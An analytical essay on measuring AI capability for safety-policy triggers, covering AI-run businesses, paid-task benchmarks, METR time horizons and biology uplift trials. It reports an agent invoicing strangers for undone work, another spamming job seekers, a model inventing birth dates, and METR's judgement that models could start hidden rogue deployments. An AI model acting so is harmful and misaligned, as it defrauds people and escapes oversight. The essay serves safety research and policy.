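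Claude was also closer to breaking even than its loss suggests. Its businesses turned 1.7% of clicks on their advertisements into sales, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. With the same advertising and prices, a 4% rate would have brought in about $1,640 and cut the five businesses' combined loss from $1,013 to around $70, not counting the cost of filling the extra orders or running the model. Still, the conversion rate, which measures a single skill, gives a better idea of how far Claude was from profitability than the ranking does. Three days is also a very short time to judge any business.

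### Priced tasks and expert judgement

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, published in February 2025, tests models on 1,488 software jobs for which clients had paid freelancers a total of $1 million. The jobs ranged from $50 repairs to a $32,000 feature. In some tasks the model writes code, and automated tests check whether the finished software works as a user would expect. In the others it acts as a manager and chooses among freelancers' proposals, and it passes if it picks the one the real manager chose. A model "earns" the original price of each task it passes.

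Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model when the test launched, earned about $400,000 of the $1 million. It passed 26% of the coding tasks in the public set. In February 2026 OpenAI reported 81% on such tasks for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the test may soon stop distinguishing between new models.

Prices are a reasonable guide to difficulty, because clients have to offer more for work that few people can do. But they also reflect what a client could afford and how many freelancers were looking for work that week, and they go out of date. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows, with larger budgets for projects that involve AI. A task worth $500 in 2024 could be worth $50 now because models can do it.

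The SWE-Lancer jobs also leave out the commercial work of finding a client, describing the problem and agreeing a price. A model can pass most of them without being able to get hired, which is one reason models can score high on paid tasks and still lose money when running a business.

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, scores work by expert judgment instead of price. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, supplied tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compare the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch with about 48%, and GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026.

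A month after GDPval, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index. It has 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Half of the projects took a person more than eleven hours. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) counted completing entire remote projects without help among AI's mature abilities.

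Models matched professionals nearly half the time on GDPval but almost never on the Remote Labor Index, only a month later. The length of the projects probably explains part of the gap. If a project consisted of five independent parts, each with a 48% chance of success, the whole would succeed 2.5% of the time. The exact match with the index's result is a coincidence, and its projects also demand more visual work, at which models were weak, but the example shows that the two results needn't conflict. Someone who followed only one of them might have concluded that AI was barely useful for paid work, from the index, or that it would replace freelancers en masse, from GDPval.

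Work that experts score well can still fall short of what an employer wants, because a manager may send back a report that meets two-thirds of the criteria. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% against the criteria that Epoch applies to people. A follow-up that November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), included the next versions of both, and no model met the standard for an employee.

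For these two model lines, performance on one kind of measure was also a poor guide to performance on another. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on Epoch's office work, but Astra made nearly three times as much money in the vending simulation. When their successors started real businesses, Claude made eleven sales and Astra made none. A policy that used "economic ability" as a trigger would have to specify which of these measures to use.

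A threshold based on paid work would also have to specify which kinds of work count. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for selecting fields by their share of the economy, since AI's effects are very uneven. Their alternative has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including biology, cybersecurity and AI research. They chose these fields for commercial reasons, but the list is closer to the dangers that safety policies cover. If scores were averaged equally across GDPval's 44 occupations, a model that went from useless to perfect in one occupation would gain only about two points overall. That weighting is sensible for labour economics, but it would make a large gain in a single dangerous skill easy to miss.

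### Two agents with the same income

Suppose that two agents sell goods through the same online marketplace for a month, and each makes $500. For simplicity, neither reinvests its profits.

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stock it can afford each week | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Profit on that stock | 2% | 30% |
| Weeks of trading | 4 | 2 |
| Trading profit | $400 | $600 |
| Luck | $100 gained | $100 lost |
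| Income | $500 | $500 |

The stronger agent makes fifteen times as much as the weaker one on each dollar of stock, but it has less capital, and an identity check kept it out of the marketplace for the first two weeks. One of its parcels then went missing, while the weaker agent received an unexpected bulk order. The weaker agent also had a human helper, who cancelled a mistaken purchase that would have cost $150. If each agent had $1,000 of stock, four weeks of trading, no helper and average luck, the stronger one would make $1,200 and the weaker one would lose $70.

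A tester can deal with luck by repeating the experiment, and with capital by giving every agent the same amount. The vending simulation does both, but even with five runs, its margins of error make several neighbouring models hard to rank. Human help is harder to control for. Andon Labs let its real vending agents ask staff to restock the machines or help with orders, but charged them a fee. The fee accounts for the help because an agent that needs more of it earns less, though the result depends on the size of the fee.

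Market access is harder still, because it is partly a real obstacle and partly an artifact of the test. If marketplaces reliably turned away AI sellers, the stronger agent's skill would be less dangerous than it looks, and a skill test would not detect this. But the obstacle could disappear at any time. If the agent obtained a verified account and $5,000 of stock, its income would rise twelvefold to $6,000 a month with no change in the model. A developer that had been reassured by the agent's low income would get no warning from new skill tests, because the model already had the skills.

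### Revenue as a trigger

A policy could require stronger safeguards once an AI system running a business by itself made a certain profit over a year. Income is hard to dismiss as evidence because strangers have paid for something. Anthropic struggled for a long time to produce compelling evidence about biological risk, and it might have found a record of earnings easier to explain to a government.

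Measuring income also captures skills that nobody thought to test, since an agent that earns a living must have every ability that earning one requires. And companies like to advertise that their products make money, which would counteract the pressure Karnofsky describes to play down what a model can do. This advantage might weaken once a high income had consequences that companies wanted to avoid. A company could, for example, keep a person nominally in charge of each business so that no income counted as the AI's own.

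The record so far suggests that the trigger would fire too late for some of the worst dangers. Three months after OpenAI found that Astra could break into well-defended systems by itself, a newer version of the model opened five businesses and made no sales. In biology, Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards in May 2025, the month before it reported that Claude could not run an office shop at a profit. Finding security holes and running a shop require different abilities, and there is no reason why models should develop the commercial ones first.

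The trigger would also depend on the law and on whether a model will break it. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and that Fable 5.2 would not enter a false birth date on a form. Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a birth date. Such refusals reduce a model's income but not its ability. That may be reassuring while the developer controls the model, but much less so if someone steals its weights and trains it to stop refusing. Suleyman's requirement that the money be earned legally makes sense for a test of useful ability. A test of danger would have to measure what the model could earn by fraud or extortion, and nobody can do that safely with real victims.

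A trigger based on earnings would miss harm that earns nothing, such as a group's attempt to release a pathogen. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours their revenue was zero, but one agent, running on Qwen 3.8, had invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Another had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, but if a few recipients had paid, the payments would have counted as a modest business success.

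The case is stronger for replication than for these other dangers, because a system that has to rent its own computers cannot last unless it earns more than it spends. The relevant figure is therefore income minus the cost of running the model, and most of these tests leave out that cost. Bottleneck Labs' agents used about $2,800 of computing and earned nothing. In the vending simulation, running GPT-6 Astra for a simulated year cost $810, and running the cheaper GPT-6 Sol cost $104, so both would have covered their costs many times over if the customers had been real. Repeated profits like these in a real market would be a good reason to act, even if no replication test had yet produced a surviving copy. But a system that steals computing power needs no income, so a lack of profits would not rule out replication.

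### A developer's own revenue

A company's total revenue is a much weaker signal of dangerous capability than what an agent earns by itself. Revenue depends on prices, marketing and how many people use the company's products for ordinary tasks such as drafting emails. It can double because a model has gained a dangerous capability or because a large employer has bought subscriptions for its staff.

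Revenue can also fall as a capability spreads. GPT-6 Sol gets 93% of Astra's score in the vending simulation for an eighth of the price. If customers switched from Astra to Sol, OpenAI's revenue from them would fall while the same ability became available to many more people. A developer also earns nothing from copies of its open-weight models that others run, or from selling its most capable model if it keeps that model for internal use, though such a model may be the one that most needs watching.

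More detailed revenue figures could be somewhat useful. A sudden rise in customer spending on work in one sensitive field might reveal an ability that the developer's tests had missed, and income from unsupervised agents would show how far customers trust them to act alone. But the ability would appear in the accounts only after customers had discovered it, built something with it and paid for the result. The $100 billion definition would have had the same delay on a much larger scale.

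## The length of task an AI can finish alone

Task length helps explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, and it can also serve as a measure of ability. METR, which wrote the 2023 replication tasks, calls this measure the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Unlike income, the time horizon doesn't depend on customers, starting capital or access to a market.

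METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of running results, that the hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is. People often mistake them for the time a model can run unattended. A model that completes a two-hour task usually does so several times faster than a person would.

### From timed tasks to a single number

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They tested models on 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a type of file from four file names, took a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours.

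To measure each task's length, they timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks they had to use their own estimates. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted this curve to each model's results:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

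Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero, so *p* is 50%.

Suppose a model completes 75% of fifteen-minute tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 3:1 to 1:3, a ninefold drop over four doublings of length. Fitting the curve requires assuming that each doubling cuts the odds by the same factor, which here is √3, or about 1.7. The odds are even two doublings above fifteen minutes, so the horizon is one hour. A real fit works the same way but uses all the tasks at once.

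| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 90% |
| 10 minutes | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 75% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% |
| 16 hours | 10% |

This model's 80% horizon is about ten minutes, a sixth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports gaps of four to ten times for more recent models. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require a great many very short tasks. For the model in the table, the 99% horizon would be about eleven seconds.

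The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than a simple version of the ten-step arithmetic would predict. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that every minute of work carries the same risk of failure, so that success decays with a half-life. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. The wider gap suggests that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a model again therefore helps less than it would if each attempt were independent.

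### The trend and its newest values

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days and that growth might have sped up since 2024. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Progress has since been faster. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. That month Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March an Anthropic model had reached half that length, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

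| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The last row is at the top of the range the suite can measure. Only five of the 228 tasks were at the long end, according to tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first*, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A tester needs plenty of tasks on both sides of the point where a model's success falls to 50% in order to locate it. If the estimate rested on five long tasks and the slope from the worked example, completing three of them instead of two would make the horizon almost three times as long. "At least 16 hours" therefore means that the model's horizon was too long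 for the suite to measure reliably, and the true figure could have been a day or a week.

METR published an update with much longer tasks on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

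The rate of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. If the suite's tasks are unusually easy, every model's horizon will be too long, but the trend will hardly change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

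### A whole task read as a general skill

Each of METR's tasks is a small end-to-end outcome, so a model that writes nine-tenths of a working program usually gets no credit. But the horizon summarises performance across many unrelated tasks, and people read it as a measure of general ability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how posts about the chart imply or state outright that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge work.

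Some evidence supports reading task length as a measure of a component skill. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. On this view, the measure mostly reflects how well a model keeps work on course, which nearly every harmful project would also require.

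Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 models and gave each model an ability score, as examiners do for students who sit tests of varying difficulty. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's time horizons. METR's chart can therefore be read as a measure of general ability at software tasks, expressed in hours because hours are easier to understand.

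Time horizons can also be a misleading measure of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for models. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily with task length beyond the current range. If tasks lasting between a week and a month are also about equally hard, models could go from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon very quickly.

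### Tidy tasks and usable work

All the original tasks had to be clear and self-contained enough for a program to mark. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this mattered by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks. This is mildly reassuring about the trend, though even the messier tasks were tidy enough to mark automatically.

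The people METR timed were also new to each task. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A one-hour horizon may therefore represent only 3 to 12 minutes of work by someone who knows the system well.

METR has also found that models do substantially worse when humans judge whether their work is usable than when it is scored automatically. In SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, models try to fix real problems in open-source software. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

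If half of all passes were unusable at every task length, the model in the worked example would produce usable work on 25% of one-hour tasks. It would have no 50% horizon, because even if it passed every task under automatic scoring, only half its work would be usable. This calculation somewhat overstates the problem, since maintainers also reject code written by people, and many rejected fixes probably need only small changes.

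Automatic scoring is a more valid guide to an AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks or copy itself than to its ability to automate AI research. Code for breaking into a server doesn't need to follow a style guide, so an automatic test of whether it works is close to the real standard. In AI research, a badly written experiment can give a wrong answer that nobody notices.

Companies' records of their own work show a larger gap. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from another index of AI ability, which may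 account for some of the gap.

### Using a horizon as a trigger

The time horizon is attractive as a trigger because it rises steadily, whereas a pass-or-fail result can jump from failure to success. *The Customer Is the Builder*, a 2026 paper on the economics of software, counts a working day as 8 hours, a week as 40, a month as 167 and a year as 2,000. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models go from a day to a week in about eight months, from a week to a month in seven, and from a month to a year in thirteen. At the 2025 rate, going from a day to a week would have taken sixteen months. A safeguard that takes a year to build, if started when models reached a day, would have been ready before they reached a week under the old trend but not under the new one.

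Steady growth also means that overstating the horizon by a constant factor only makes the forecast early by a fixed time. If models' horizon on real work is a quarter of their horizon on METR's tasks, they will reach any given horizon on real work two doublings later.

| Reason the published horizon may be too long | Factor | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 | 4 months |
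| 80% success needed instead of 50% | 4 to 10 | 7 to 12 months |
| Comparison with people who know the system | 5 to 18 | 8 to 15 months |
| Companies' own work instead of benchmark tasks | 33 to 41 | 18 to 19 months |

These factors overlap, so adding the delays together would count some of the time twice. The delays would also grow if the gap between benchmarks and real work widened, as Naam argues it has since June. Even so, if METR's chart overstated real ability fortyfold, correcting it would add about a year and a half of warning time. That does not justify waiting to start on a safeguard that takes two years to build.

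The relevant horizon depends on the threat. A horizon of a day probably covers much of the work of breaking into a poorly defended machine and installing a model there, as Palisade's agents did. A week or a month is more relevant to writing elaborate malicious software or carrying out a research project without supervision. For biological weapons, a horizon measured on software tasks is little evidence of whether someone could do the laboratory work. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work, so a policy would need a separate horizon for each danger.

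Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint, which covered software tasks of two to eight hours, came close to using this measure. The best published horizon rose from just over two hours in August 2025 to about twelve by the following February, so models passed through that entire range in roughly six months.

A policy would also have to specify how to treat the margin of error. Suppose the trigger were a 50% horizon of one working week. If it were met once testers could no longer rule out a horizon that long, Opus 4.6 would have triggered the policy in February 2026, because its confidence interval reached 66 hours. If it required a central estimate of a week, nothing would have triggered the policy until METR's November update, nine months later.

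### From short horizons to low risk

Evaluators can use a short horizon to argue that a model is unable to complete a harmful project alone. If the project would take an expert a month, a model that fails half of all two-hour tasks is unlikely to finish it. With the slope from the worked example, a model with GPT-5's horizon would succeed at a month-long task about 3% of the time. This argument is fairly strong when the project is many times longer than the horizon, but it doesn't apply when a person divides the work into two-hour pieces for the model and checks each one.

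By early 2026 horizons were too long to be very reassuring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study, conducted that February and March, of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that these models could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also judged that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

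That conclusion drew on much more than the time horizon. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's moves. METR was therefore relying on agents' lack of particular component skills to limit a risk it could no longer rule out based on task length. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

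### When no task is long enough

Long tasks take a lot of work to build because someone has to spend days doing each one to establish how long it takes. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in METR's January suite had times measured on people. In *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant says that even the incomplete set of human times behind METR's suite took several researcher-years to collect. The same participant expects longer tasks to be less valid, since most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not self-contained.

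When a model outgrows a task suite, other people extrapolate to estimate its horizon. *Over eight months of progress in two* used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate Mythos Preview's horizon at 87 hours, well above METR's upper limit of 55. A developer that wanted to avoid a trigger could cite the 16 hours, while a critic could cite the 87. The old suite could not have shown that any model had reached a policy threshold of 100 hours. A sensible policy would apply Karnofsky's rule for limit evaluations and treat a model that has outgrown the suite as possibly over the threshold.

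METR is also trying tasks that a program cannot mark. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that a year earlier every model's evaluation designs were "clearly below the bar", while those of Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above" it. These tasks are too few to support a trend line, but they test a skill that automatically marked tasks miss, and models have begun to improve at it. In METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

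## Biology: question tests, computer tasks and a laboratory trial

A language model cannot do the physical work of making a biological weapon, so most research measures uplift, meaning how much a model helps people do such work. The cheapest studies ask models questions about laboratory problems. Others have novices solve biology problems on a computer, with or without a model's help, and one large trial put novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. All three kinds of study used OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, so their results differ mainly because of what researchers measured, and much less because of differences between models.

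### Questions that most virologists get wrong

The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, covers practical problems in virology, such as why an experiment has failed. Each question comes with a list of statements, and a correct answer includes all the true ones and none of the false ones. In early 2025, o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to an essay for METR by one of the laboratory trial's organisers.

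That comparison reflects the test's difficulty more than o3's accuracy. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives the experts' average score as 22%, so a model could beat nearly all of them and still get most of the questions wrong. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult any source except an AI or a colleague.

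Once models beat the experts, developers could no longer use such scores to argue that a model was safe. The test also leaves out much of what makes laboratory work hard for a novice. The experts who wrote the questions had already noticed each problem and described it in precise technical language. A novice would have to do both before a model could help, and then recognise a wrong answer.

### Novices at a computer

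Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested whether novices could get this knowledge from the models. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, usually did one long coding or design task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

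All participants could search the internet. Those with AI could also consult several models, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Participants with AI answered correctly over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those without.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. A 5% success rate means odds of 1 to 19, and 17% means odds of about 1 to 5, so the odds rose about fourfold while accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. The two measures differ much more at higher scores. An increase from 50% to 80% also quadruples the odds but raises accuracy only 1.6-fold. A policy with a threshold of "fourfold uplift" would have to specify whether it meant odds or accuracy.

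The gain was too large to attribute to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. It varied widely across the eight sets of tasks, as these average scores show.

| Task set | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% |
| One coding task from a set for AI agents | 17% | 78% |
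| Long-Form Virology | 58% | 53% |

On the first two tests, novices with AI did better than experts without it, who scored 22% and 31%. AI made no clear difference on Long-Form Virology, an expert-level design problem. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so participants could read it instead of searching the literature. They didn't give the paper to the models. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

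If their explanation is right, much of AI's help on such a problem comes from finding the right source, and a person who already has the source gains little. But this one test has so many flaws that it is weak evidence for or against uplift on long projects.

The study has other weaknesses. The results for the written questions come from only ten people, and some participants had experience of testing language models or writing prompts, which most novices lack. Participants also knew whether they were using AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. These problems could have inflated the gain, but they probably don't account for all of it. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for example, the models scored 41% on average without human help, so novices could have got most of their gain by copying their answers.

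### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants.

The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants attempted five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory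 and a statement of each goal, but no instructions for reaching it. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual biological safety filters switched off.

To guard against bias, Active Site registered its main measure in advance, and the people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies had an interest in a reassuring result. They advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

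The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
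| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the core tasks had been independent, about 1% of the internet group and 2% of the AI group would have completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher, partly because participants had to grow cells successfully before trying to produce the virus, and probably also because some people were good at all the tasks. The main result depended on just nine people, and two more successes with AI would have put that group ahead.

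Hong and colleagues also split the four tasks after the liquid-measuring exercise into 22 steps and recorded how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead at every step except the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's own summary, which counts the steps differently, has the AI group ahead at 16 of 17.) If the steps were independent and each group were equally likely to lead at each one, the AI group would have about a 1 in 180,000 chance of leading at 21 or more. But anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few people who start well can put their group ahead at every later step. Using a model that accounts for this, Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This is decent evidence of a benefit, but far weaker than a lead at 21 of 22 steps suggests.

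Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in another statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a moderate hindrance, no effect or more than a doubling of the chance of success. The researchers devised this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves a little less trust, but other versions of the model gave similar estimates.

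The trial showed no sign that the gain compounds across the steps of a project. In the same model, the estimated gain was 1.32-fold for the three core tasks together, slightly less than the 1.4-fold gain for a typical single task. Compounding could matter a lot, since a 1.4-fold gain on each of five independent steps would multiply to more than fivefold.

### What a trial of this size can detect

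Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people in either group completed them that the trial was much less sensitive than intended.

Suppose AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The true difference would be 6.6 percentage points, but with groups of this size the measured difference has a standard error of about 4.8 points. To be significant in a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, the measured difference has to be at least 1.645 standard errors, or 7.9 points. The true difference is smaller than that, so the trial would detect it only about 39% of the time by this approximation, and 29% of the time with Fisher's exact test, the stricter method that Hong and colleagues used. Their own calculation gives 36% for a doubling of the odds.

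A rise of 15 points, from 6.6% to 21.6%, would be much easier to detect. The trial would detect it 85% of the time, or 81% with the exact test. The measured difference would have to reach about 9.3 points to be significant. Since five people finished without AI, at least thirteen would have had to finish with it.

The null result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn large numbers of novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but it is only weak evidence against a doubling of the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from this base rate, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had.

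The base rate of success is probably much lower for a real attacker, because Active Site supplied the materials and the laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. If one novice in a thousand could complete a real project unaided and AI raised that to two, a trial would need more than 18,000 people in each group to detect the change. Nobody will run a trial that large, so researchers have to infer the effect of AI on rare successes from tasks that many people can complete. Growing cells was the most informative core task for this reason. The AI group finished it about six days sooner and had a higher success rate, although the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance.

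### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

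| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though the comparison is noisy because there were only 17 of them. The superforecasters were close on the internet group's success rate but expected AI to double it. The trial doesn't show that they were wrong about AI, because a trial of this size would have failed to detect the effect more than half the time even if their forecasts had been exactly right.

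Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters then considered a hypothetical later trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with only 5% of those without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%, roughly double the earlier figure. They evidently saw the trial as a valid measure of part of the danger, but thought that most of the risk depended on other things, such as who wants to cause an outbreak and whether they can get the materials. These are opinions and could be wrong in either direction, but they give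 a rough idea of how much a laboratory result changes the risk, which someone choosing a trigger needs to know and can't learn from the trial alone.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

One objection to the trial is that complete beginners are the last people AI will make dangerous. A trained biologist knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so should benefit from a model long before a beginner does. On this view, a policy that waits for novice uplift will miss the period when models are already helping people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices.

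The case for studying novices is that there are so many of them. If they outnumber trained biologists a thousand to one and are equally likely to want to do harm, biologists are the greater danger only if each is more than a thousand times as likely to succeed. A gap that large is quite possible for a difficult weapon that almost no novice could make, even with a model's help. It becomes less likely as models improve, so the most important group to test may change over time.

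Half of the trial's participants were studying biological sciences, and prior experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped participants grow cells. But nearly all of them had very little experience, so the comparison doesn't show how much AI would help people with a degree and a few years in a laboratory.

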